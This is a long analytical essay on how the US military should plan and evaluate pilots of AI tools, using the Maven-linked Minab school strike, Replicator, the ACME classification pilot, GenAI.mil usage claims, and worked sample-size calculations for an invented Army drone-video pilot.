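The campaign against Iran used a target-nomination tool at very high speed. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, though many teams were working in parallel and many of the targets had probably been on lists for years. Pentagon data cited by Kane and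 Chaudhry put the total at 13,000 after 38 days.

On the first day, 28 February 2026, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 168. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school is on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and that its site was once part of the navy's base there.

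The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The finding about the point of impact does not settle what the planners believed, since they could have aimed at the building because they thought it was still military.

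Most press accounts point to an old record. Just Security wrote that a preliminary military inquiry traced the strike to outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but nobody saw the note because the systems were not connected. CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", although the target-development platform displayed such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

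There is much less agreement about AI's role. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who build and check target lists (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The compound had probably been on such a list for a long time, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven played a larger part, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing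 civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. The Pentagon has published no findings that blame anyone, so the headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) claims too much. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

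These accounts are mostly compatible. An old record could have passed through Maven to a planner who trusted the result and had little time to doubt it. It is still unclear whether Maven made the strike more likely. Planners working from the same record without the software might have chosen the same building. A slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph. Better software might also have caught the error. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times they would like an automatic cross-check against public maps.

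To choose between these possibilities, investigators would need to know what Maven showed the planners, whether a warning was on the screen and how long anyone looked at it. They would also need to know how often outdated records ended up on the lists when people compiled them without the software, a baseline the Pentagon has not published. The closest comparison is from Somalia, where Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI had reduced civilian harm, though those were older tools in a very different campaign.

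The inquiry has moved slowly in public. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The formal investigation began in March. CNN's sources, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, said its findings reached Central Command in April but that a standard further review of all the intelligence on the strike had not begun by early July. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By 26 November the Pentagon had still released nothing.

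Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary calls for a rule that forces a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A full pause would be a lot to ask during a war, since Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked against recent images. That would have slowed the strikes somewhat, but nobody would have had to settle the argument about AI first.

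### Drawing the boundary of a pilot

An invented pilot shows how to apply this. The Army has 24 intelligence teams that watch drone video and report the vehicles they see. Their analysts work by eye and miss 20% of the vehicles. A company offers software that draws a box around each vehicle, and the Army wants to know whether the software would help the teams miss fewer.

The 20% figure is made up but not outlandish. Pentagon data published in 2024, which Livingstone cites, show that human analysts identified objects with 84% accuracy. Maven's accuracy was roughly 60%, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Current software may be far better, but the drop in bad weather is a reason to choose carefully where a pilot like this one begins.

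Army analysts could use the boxes to write reports about traffic on a road, and targeting staff could use them to pick candidates for a strike. The pilot covers only the reports. Nobody may nominate a target based on a box, or on a report that relies on one. If targeting staff become interested in a vehicle because of a report, an analyst from outside the pilot must first find and identify it in the original video, with the boxes switched off.

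This limit keeps most errors correctable. If the software misses a truck, the team can find it later in the stored video, and if it marks a shed as a truck, the team can send a correction. Some errors could still cause permanent harm, because a patrol might drive into vehicles that nobody reported. But patrols already run that risk because analysts miss one vehicle in five, so the Army needs to find out whether the software raises or lowers it.

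A written rule alone will not keep the reports out of targeting. Reports go into databases, which other staff search months later without knowing how the reports were produced. If the press accounts are right, the Minab record persisted in much this way after the facts had changed. Each report in the pilot therefore carries the date of the video and a label identifying it as produced with the help of software. Both must stay with the report when it is copied into other systems.

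Because of this limit, even if the software turns out to be excellent, the Army will have learned little about using it for targeting and will need another pilot with stricter checks. Some commander will probably complain about this, and the complaint will be partly fair. But the Army would then be deciding about targeting with measured error rates, which it does not have at the start.

The shortest useful version of this check takes three people half a day: someone who uses the tool, someone who runs it and someone who receives its output. They follow a typical output from the screen to the last person who acts on it. On a single page, they write down the first action nobody could undo, who would spot an error before then, and how much time that person would have. If they cannot name that person, they should treat the use as irreversible, even if the tool looks harmless.

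## Fixing the question, the measure and the end date

The Army has limited its vehicle-marking pilot to traffic reports. Before the pilot starts, the Army must also decide what it wants to find out and what it will do with the answer. A one-page plan should state the decision the pilot will inform, the question, one main measure, the results that would lead to wider use or to stopping, an end date and the name of the person who decides.

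The page that sets out the question, the measure and the end date is much less useful if somebody writes it after the pilot. Once people have worked with a tool for three months, some of them like it, the company hopes for a larger order, and an officer has told a general that things are going well. Almost any result can then pass for success. If analysts miss as many vehicles as before, somebody will point out that they write their reports faster. A written, dated threshold makes it harder to change the definition of success in this way.

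### GAO's five practices

GAO's *DATA Act* (2016) contains the best official checklist for such a plan, although it reviews a civilian pilot that didn't involve weapons or AI. A 2014 law required the White House budget office to test ways of reducing the paperwork that recipients of federal grants and contracts must file. The Department of Health and Human Services ran the grants half as six trials, and the budget office's procurement staff led the contracts half. GAO drew the checklist's five practices from its earlier work and from research on evaluation, then compared the plans for both halves with them.

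| GAO's practice | What the plan's author must write down | What GAO found missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, measurable objectives | The question, in a form that a number can answer | The contracts plan did not state what the pilot would test |
| A method for gathering data | What to count, how often, and what to compare it with | In a trial of an online glossary, nothing would show whether people filled in forms faster because of the glossary or because they already knew the terms |
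| Criteria for judging whether the results apply more widely | How closely the pilot's users and conditions resemble those of wider use | One trial took all its participants from a single agency, and its plan did not explain how the results would apply to the whole government |
| A plan for analysis | Who analyzes the data, when, and how large a change counts | Nobody had decided how much time saved would count as a real reduction, or whether to measure it in minutes or hours |
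| Two-way communication with the people affected | Whom to consult, from the design to the final assessment | People affected by the contracts half repeatedly asked for details and got none |

The staff ran the contracts half of the pilot without a question to answer. The law required 12 months of data. The staff wanted to test a website where construction contractors would file their payroll reports, but they had not built it. They told GAO that they had met the requirement anyway, because they had opened an online forum for comments in May 2015. They also counted everyone who commented as a participant, though none of the comments mentioned payroll reports. An AI office makes much the same mistake when it presents log-ins as evidence.

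The staff's defense was that they preferred agile development, in which a team improves a product in short steps as it learns, and meant to refine their approach as the prototype took shape. Many AI developers would say the same, and they would be right about the tool. A team shouldn't keep a bad screen layout for 90 days just because it is in the plan. But the pilot's question can stay the same while the tool changes. If the question turns out to be wrong, the decider can replace it before anyone looks at the results, recording the date and the reason.

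Three years later, GAO's *DATA Act* (2019) concluded that the pilot had effectively tested its approaches for grants but not for contracts. This is what one would expect from the earlier review, though one pilot is limited evidence. The grants plan was also weak at first, with no clear method for five of its six trials, but health officials told GAO that they had revised it to address many of the criticisms. Critical review before a pilot starts can apparently improve a weak plan enough to make the test effective.

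GAO's list includes setting criteria for whether, how and when to make a pilot part of normal work, but not naming who will decide or stating what result would end the pilot. Defense pilots need both, as the extension of the Army's Data Operations Center suggests.

### Replicator, a number with a deadline

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative. The Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in domains such as the air and the sea. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat. The purpose was to deter China, whose forces were modernizing quickly. Replicator was a program for buying and fielding drones, not a pilot in the sense used here, but its leaders presented it as a trial of a faster method. Unlike many pilots, it had a public target with a date.

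The fullest account is *Move Fast and Scale* (June 2026), by Hicks and Sherman. Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter, so both have a stake in how people remember the initiative. They say Hicks's team started by writing the press release and answers to likely questions, a method borrowed from Amazon. This helped the team resist officials who later wanted to add their own wishes to the goal. However, a pilot plan has to commit the team to a test, not only to a promise as a press release does. Reporters could ask whether thousands of drones had arrived, but they had no public standard for what the drones should be able to do on arrival.

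Hicks announced the goal before anyone had chosen any systems. The armed services then nominated candidates, and the regional military commands, especially the Indo-Pacific command, said what they needed. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated the work. Matching needs with systems normally takes one to two years because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's staff got the offices onto a secure call and settled questions on the spot. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement, and troops received the first ones in May 2024. That summer she approved a second group, which included software to let different kinds of drones communicate and work together. The effort was to cost about $1 billion over two years.

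In an August 2024 speech, Hicks denied that the Pentagon was repeating the old mistake of concurrency: "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done". But The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials picked them. It also reported that the Pentagon had had trouble with drone boats and with the software meant to control large numbers of drones from different makers. Hicks and Sherman partly confirm the first point, mentioning in a note that some of the nominated systems still needed hardware or software work. A two-year effort can reasonably include a few immature systems, but a drone that exists only on paper can hardly add to the thousands due in the field by the deadline unless everything goes right.

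Just before the deadline, T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase of Replicator at DIU until early that summer, said the team had delivered "hundreds" of drones and had "thousands more on contract". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* noted that the number delivered was below the goal. A defense official told the outlet that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition" of "proven" capabilities to military users, but gave no figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress had also struggled to get information.

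Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left the Pentagon in January 2025. They cannot say whether it met its goal by August or, if it didn't, why. They describe two obstacles. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and no regular one for 2025, and wind and wildfires in California interrupted production at one supplier. By the time reporters asked about the result, Hicks, Allen and DIU's director, Doug Beck, had all left, so the people who had to answer were not the ones who had set the target.

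The first phase then moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command. A second phase, Replicator 2, began in September 2024 to protect bases and troops from small drones. In August 2025, Hegseth moved its resources to a new counter-drone task force, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The US commander in the Indo-Pacific said in December 2025 that the original effort was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in exercises.

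On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for another reorganization. A new Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department wants to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October. The other milestones Vincent lists concern guidance, career fields and talks with Congress about the command's legal powers. In early December, it was still unclear where the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would fit in the new command.

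### What a delivery count can teach

A count of deliveries measures supply. If thousands of drones arrive on time, then companies can build them, Congress will pay for them and officials can sign contracts quickly enough. People seriously doubted all of this in 2023. Replicator partly answered those doubts by showing that the Pentagon could go from an announcement to first deliveries in about nine months, at least for systems that were nearly ready.

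The number of drones delivered doesn't measure whether they are worth having. Suppose one program delivers 3,000 drones and one in five completes its mission, while another delivers 900 and four in five do. The first program is far ahead by number delivered, but only 600 of its drones complete their missions, compared with 720 of the second program's.

A low count also doesn't show what caused it. In mid-2025, the number of drones could have been low because of late budgets, a stopped factory or designs that were not ready, and each of these needs a different remedy. The wording of the goal caused more trouble, because "multiple thousands" has no clear minimum. The total was in the hundreds counting drones that troops had received, but in the thousands counting those the Pentagon had ordered.

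The Pentagon would have learned a good deal more if it had also measured the share of delivered drones that ordinary troops could launch, control in mixed groups and bring to the right place during the exercises that forces in the Pacific were already holding. Hicks had good reason to hide the details from China, but officials can set a threshold in a classified plan. Secrecy does make it harder for outsiders to trust the result. The Congressional Research Service warned that the lack of information could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analyzed Replicator's capabilities and costs.

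Replicator's defenders reply that critics are measuring the wrong thing. Hicks and Sherman write that it was "never just about buying drones". The person in Hicks's office who devised it first presented it as a "Trojan Horse". The whole department would learn to buy faster from one visible success with drones, and the services would then continue with their own money. Some evidence supports the defenders. More than 30 companies won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors. In July 2025, under a new administration, Congress passed a law that provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the same law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had chosen, though no official has confirmed their figure.

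It is unclear how much of this is due to Replicator. The war in Ukraine was making cheap drones look indispensable in the same years, and Congress might have paid for them anyway. If the purpose was to change buying practice, officials needed to measure that too. They could have recorded the months from nomination to first delivery, both for Replicator's systems and for similar ones outside it. Hicks and Sherman end their history by asking whether the initiative led to effective capabilities, and whether it changed how the department behaves or had "no discernible effect on business-as-usual". Officials should have included these questions in a plan in August 2023, when they could still have arranged to answer them.

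Hicks and Sherman draw five lessons for reformers:

- Set goals that are both ambitious and realistic.
- Give the people whose help you need a reason to want the reform to succeed.
- Lead from the top.
- Keep paying attention after the launch, and correct the course as you learn.
- Communicate well, which can include saying little in public.

Hicks and Sherman's advice is mostly about getting an initiative through a reluctant bureaucracy, and it is convincing for that purpose. People who have run a pilot will recognize their description of colleagues who kept trying to expand the goal. Their advice about attention after the launch is the most useful for finding out whether a tool works. They note that political and military leaders seldom stay for even one full cycle of a program, and they advise reformers to work out the oversight before they begin. A pilot's plan should therefore name a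 post as well as a person to oversee it, and any successor should sign the plan on arrival.

### The classification pilot

The Pentagon has a chance to write the plan before its AI pilot for classified information starts. DefenseScoop reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the pilot in a memo of 5 October 2026 and gave the department six months to begin a small-scale deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. ACME would help with original classification decisions, the first rulings on how secret a piece of information is. Several hundred officials now have the authority to make them. According to a government notice to industry in August, these officials use outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much, and there is a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

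The pilot serves a clear decision. If it succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. The memo puts the Air Force's top civilian official in charge, which is sensible for running the pilot, but Feinberg or another official outside the Air Force should decide whether the pilot succeeded, because the Air Force built the tool. The six months in the memo are a deadline for starting, so the plan needs a separate end date.

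The full memo may cover more than the passages DefenseScoop quotes, including what counts as success. The share of documents that ACME classifies correctly would be a misleading measure. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the vast majority of information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Suppose 50 documents in a sample of 1,000 are truly sensitive. A tool that classifies the other 950 correctly but marks ten of the 50 too low is right 99% of the time, yet it leaves a fifth of the sensitive documents underprotected.

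A better main measure is the share of sensitive documents that the tool marks too low, because officials can usually lower a marking that is too high but cannot take back a leak. The plan also needs a limit on over-classification, since a tool could score perfectly on this measure by marking everything top secret, and excessive secrecy is one of the problems Feinberg wants to fix. The plan could require that ACME over-classify no more often than officials do now. Classification depends partly on judgment, so experienced reviewers should check the sample without knowing whether a person or the software chose each marking.

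A count of errors per document would miss some risks. Wallin warned, for example, that an adversary can piece together a secret from individually harmless documents. The plan should acknowledge this gap and call for a separate check before wider use. GAO's practice on wider application also matters here, because the next step after a small trial would be the whole department, and results from Air Force maintenance records would be weak evidence of performance on Navy submarine plans. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. Because these errors are so rare and so harmful, a short pilot may not include enough sensitive documents to reveal them.

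By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) was already calling the effort a rollout. A headline is weak evidence, but once everybody talks about a trial as if it were a launch, an official who wants to stop it will need a threshold to cite.

### The plan for the 24 teams

The invented Army pilot is simpler because everyone can agree on what a vehicle is. This is its plan:

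| Line | What the Army writes |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Whether all 24 teams should use the software for traffic reports |
| Question | Do teams miss fewer vehicles with the software than without it? |
| Main measure | The share of vehicles visible in the video that the team does not report |
| Widen the use if | Teams with the software miss 15% or less, and report no more false vehicles than teams without it |
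| Stop if | They miss 20% or more |
| Anything else | No wider use; the decider may order one more pilot of an improved version, with a new plan |
| End date | Day 90, when the software goes off unless the decider has signed a decision to continue |
| Decider | The colonel responsible for the teams' reports, by name, or that officer's successor |
| People to consult | Analysts, the patrol planners who read the reports, and the company |

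The limit on false vehicles serves the same purpose as the limit on over-classification. Without it, software that drew a box around every shed and haystack could look successful because it would miss very few trucks. The Army can also record how long each report takes and whether the analysts like the software. Those figures may help explain the result, but they cannot make up for a failure on the main measure.

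To set the threshold at 15%, the Army has to judge what improvement would justify the price of the software, the training and the risk that analysts get worse at working by eye. Missing 15% of vehicles instead of 20% means that the teams find 50 more in every 1,000. Another army with cheaper software or more dangerous roads might reasonably choose 18%.

A miss rate of 17% on day 90 would still be better than 20%, and the plan allows a second attempt, but such a small improvement can be luck. If reviewers check only 100 vehicles, teams with a true miss rate of 20% still have about a 13% chance of missing 15% or fewer. With 1,000 vehicles, that chance is practically zero if sightings are independent. Often they aren't, because a team that overlooks one truck in a convoy may overlook them all, so the Army should collect more data than this simple calculation suggests.

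Ninety days gives the analysts time to get past the clumsy first weeks and probably to see some bad weather. It is also short enough that they will still remember how to work without the boxes, and that the company will not have replaced its model several times. But it does not cover every season. If the pilot runs from May to July, the Army will not learn how the model performs in snow, and the colonel should either limit wider use to similar conditions or check again in winter.

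The automatic switch-off on day 90 reverses the usual default, so the colonel has to act to keep the tool. That takes a minute if the results are good, which makes the switch-off less harsh than it may look. The colonel should not be the manager who bought the software, because that officer would be judging their own purchase.

The shortest useful version of the plan is one sentence with a number, a date and a name: "We will widen the use only if teams miss 15% of vehicles or less by day 90, and Colonel X decides." The decider and one experienced user can write it in half a day, most of which they will spend agreeing on the number. They send the sentence to someone outside the program, who keeps a dated copy, before anyone switches the tool on.

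## Comparing the tool with the work done without it

The question in the Army's plan is whether teams miss fewer vehicles with the software than without it, so somebody has to measure both. In public, officials usually report how many people use a military AI tool and how much they like it, but seldom how the same work would have gone without it.

### What user counts leave out

GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months of its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had almost 1.7 million by early July 2026, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

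Officials' figures for GenAI.mil use conflict. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In September Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). A day later, Graham reported 2 million users in one week, more than Mazol said had ever used the portal. Perhaps one official counted accounts and another counted people. Michael and Mazol also gave different dates for the baseline of 80,000 AI users. Michael said December 2025, while Mazol said the start of Trump's second term, 11 months earlier.

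Even a perfect count of GenAI.mil's users would not show whether the portal helps them, and the count can rise because a tool people need has moved there. In June the Department of War moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the portal, so someone who only wants to look up a regulation may now count as an AI user.

The best-known claim about the portal's effect concerns reports to Congress. Imitating what people say, Michael described a happy employee who loads the papers into the portal and gets a report in five hours that would have taken 200 hours of staff time. Michael did not name a specific report. Another official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to write such a report with GenAI.mil and heard a week later that it was the team's best in five years, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is encouraging, but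 the team was judging its own report.

Nobody has published a log of the hours for either number, and it is unclear what the five hours include. If a 200-hour report consists of 60 hours of drafting and 140 hours of collecting data, checking it and getting offices to agree, software that cuts the drafting to five hours reduces the total to 145 hours. That saving of 28% is excellent, but much smaller than 98%.

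This would be one of the easiest claims in the department to test. Congress required about 1,400 defense reports in 2020, according to a GAO count that Rogelberg cites. An office could pick 100 of them and toss a coin for each to decide whether its staff may use the portal. About half would be written the old way once more, which would harm nobody. Staff would log their hours until the final signature, and readers who don't know which reports were written with the portal would mark the errors.

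The figures for Maven have the same gap. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Mazol attributed this to the Iran campaign and to people who see "the power of it". The deputy secretary had also ordered the department to make Maven permanent, and officials were sending it to every command, so the increase partly reflects those decisions. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, pointed to the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. To credit Maven with those strikes, one would have to know how many targets the same planners, aircraft and missiles could have struck without it, and how many of the targets were the right ones.

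Maven's history shows how badly a count of deployment sites can mislead. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that the project had orders to field AI by the end of 2017. It met the deadline by sending software that identified objects in drone video to special operators in Somalia, who found it useless and disconnected it. A count of sites would still have recorded a success. Later, during a raid, an improved version detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. That story is true and impressive, but it is easier to remember than Maven's errors, and more than half of its detections were still wrong at the time.

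### The 20 people and the 2,000

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) wrote that about 20 people using the system could match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in US military history. Two years later, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

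Probasco studied what it took to build the system, and the methods suit that question. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and in June 2023 it watched one development exercise. The study was not designed to measure the corps's performance against that in Iraq. Probasco makes the comparison in a few sentences, gives no source for it and does not define the "performance" that the corps matched.

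The two cells also differed in more than software. One worked in a real war, against an enemy who moved and hid, while the other worked in exercises. Some of the 2,000 may have done jobs that an exercise doesn't need. Satellites, networks and computers also improved in the 20 years between the two. Probasco discloses that the corps was a formal partner in the study and supplied data and access. The corps also had a strong interest in its system looking good.

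The figure still deserves some weight. Before Maven, according to Stanley, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and software that ends such copying must save a good deal of labor. If only a tenth of the 2,000 did the work that the exercise reproduced, the ratio would drop from 100 to ten, which is still very large. But it would be reckless to cut a targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 on this evidence.

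The corps could have made a fair comparison, because it developed the software in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises. Two cells of 20 people could have worked through the same practice targets, one with Maven and one with the older systems, then swapped systems. Observers who knew the right answers would have recorded errors as well as time. Errors matter because Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each person in a cell of 20 only 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally.

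In Probasco's study, soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate switched it off. On another occasion, they saw that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and they worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers were comparing the output with what they could see for themselves, so their actions are better evidence than a user count. A log of when and why they switched algorithms off would be worth keeping.

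Officials' accounts from November 2026 are mixed and contain no figures. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off analysts. But Damchik also said that companies keep overpromising automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said that AI helps people in areas such as personnel and logistics but does not replace them. Damchik's praise is more credible because it came with a criticism. Still, both officials manage information technology, and neither reported a comparison of analysts working with and without AI.

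The Air Force has come closer to such a comparison in a series of experiments called DASH. The second, in 2025, compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by crews with and without help from software, according to the Department of War. In the third, that fall, AI tools from six companies competed with military personnel at planning operations. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported that the people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable, compared with 97% for the best tool.

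Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the effort, was careful about this result. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' usual training and used unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the entire briefing package so that its software could read it. Reporting the best of six tools also tends to overstate how good that tool is. If six equally good tools each wrote 30 plans and each plan had an 85% chance of being viable, luck alone would lift the top score to about 93% on average. This effect is too small to explain a gap between 48% and 97%, but it is a reason to test the winner again. The third experiment also compared software with people, but a commander thinking of buying the software needs to know how well people work with it.

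### Five ways to compare

| Design | How it works | When it fits | Who goes without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after | Measure the work, bring in the tool, measure again | The effect should be large and quick, and little else is changing | Nobody, once the tool arrives |
| Shadow mode | The tool runs on live data while people work as before | Before first use, or where acting on a wrong output could do harm | Everybody, for a few weeks |
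| Random assignment of tasks | A coin toss decides, job by job, whether the tool is on | There are many similar jobs that don't depend on one another | No person or unit, only some jobs |
| Random assignment of units | Half the units, chosen by lot, get the tool | The tool changes how a whole unit works | The other half, until the pilot ends |
| Staggered start | Every unit gets the tool, in random order | Delivery or training will take months anyway | Nobody for good, though some wait longer |

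Only random assignment of units denies the tool to anyone for the whole pilot.

A before-and-after comparison costs the least and is the easiest to get wrong, because other conditions can change along with the tool. Suppose the vehicle teams miss 20% of vehicles by eye in a clear spring and would miss 26% by eye in a dusty summer. If they miss 20% with the software that summer, it is helping them find six more vehicles in every 100, but the comparison shows no improvement. The comparison can just as easily show an improvement that the software didn't cause, for example if the analysts were new in spring and had learned their job by summer. The design works well enough for a tool that cuts a two-day job to ten minutes, since neither dust nor practice can do that.

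Shadow mode measures the tool's accuracy, but not what people will do with its output. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Analysts who trust the boxes may stop looking at the rest of the screen, and then the team does worse than the software's accuracy would suggest. The published accuracy figures of 84% for human analysts and roughly 60% for Maven have a similar limit, because they compare people alone with software alone. An analyst using Maven could be more or less accurate than either.

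Forecasts are especially well suited to shadow mode, because someone can seal each prediction and check it against events after the date has passed. *Raven Sentry* describes a prototype of that name that predicted which areas of Afghanistan were at risk of insurgent attack. Once troops act on such warnings, the predictions become much harder to check, because a week without attacks can mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrols it prompted kept the attackers away.

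Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without the software usually gives the most information for the effort, because the same analysts work both ways in the same weeks and weather. The risk is that one way of working affects the other. Analysts who get used to the boxes the software draws around vehicles may look less carefully without them, which makes the software look more useful than it is. Analysts may also learn from the boxes where vehicles are often hidden, which makes the software look less useful than it is. Measuring the analysts' miss rate before the pilot helps to detect both effects, since their miss rate without the software should stay close to that baseline if neither is occurring.

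Some tools can't be turned on for one job and off for the next. Planning software that changes how a headquarters runs its meetings, for example, will affect every order the headquarters writes. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends assigning whole groups when people in a group share information or practice. However, assigning a few whole groups gives much weaker evidence than assigning the same number of people one by one.

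A staggered start, known in medicine as a stepped wedge trial, is valid when a tool would have to be rolled out in phases anyway, according to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*. If the delay exists mainly to measure the tool's effect, however, it is ethical only while there is real doubt that the tool works. The analysis should compare units that have the tool with units still waiting for it in the same weeks. Otherwise, because more units have the tool in later weeks, the analysis would attribute to the tool anything else that improved over time.

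Randomizing the order in which people are trained can be useful even when everyone already has the tool. *A group randomized control trial* describes how the Canadian military tested a mental-readiness course that all its recruits were already taking. The researchers could not withhold the course, so they randomly assigned platoons to take it in week 2 or week 9 of basic training. Between those weeks, they could compare platoons that had taken the course with platoons that had not. GenAI.mil offers a similar opportunity. According to DefenseScoop, 50,000 people had signed up for training on the portal by June and there was still a waiting list. If the department drew names from that list at random, it could compare the work of people it had trained with the work of those still waiting, and nobody would lose anything they would otherwise have had.

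### How much video the Army needs

The vehicle pilot involves many short, similar tasks, so it is well suited to random assignment. Before an analyst opens a clip of drone video, a computer randomly selects, with equal odds, whether the boxes will appear. All 24 teams have the software, but they work as they do today on clips without boxes.

Suppose the teams miss 20% of vehicles by eye and would miss 15% with the software. The Army wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, where none exists. The standard formula then gives the number of vehicles for each arm, meaning each of the two groups of clips:

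(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The first bracket reflects the two chances the Army chose, and the second reflects how much the counts vary by luck. The 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because it is squared, detecting a small improvement takes many more vehicles. A fall from 20% to 17.5% would take about 3,800 per arm.

Each of the 24 teams gets about 38 of the 900 vehicles in each arm. Every team works both with and without the boxes, so an unusually observant team raises the results in both arms about equally and does not distort the comparison.

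The 38 is a little low because vehicles in the same clip are not independent. If a clip shows five vehicles on average and the correlation between them is 0.1, the Army needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many. That is 53 per arm for each team, or about 2,500 vehicles in 500 clips.

Reviewers from outside the teams also have to establish how many vehicles were really there. They go through the stored video slowly, without the software's boxes and without knowing which clips had them. If they used the software, they would tend to miss the same vehicles it missed and would overrate it. Ten-minute clips add up to about 84 hours of video, so a reviewer who watches everything twice needs some four weeks. This is the most time-consuming part of the comparison. The Army should calculate the result only once, at the end, because checking it repeatedly makes a false success more likely.

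The same count gives the current miss rate for clips reviewed by eye. If dust raises that rate to 26%, the plan's 15% threshold no longer sets the standard the colonel intended. A threshold set five percentage points below the current by-eye miss rate is safer.

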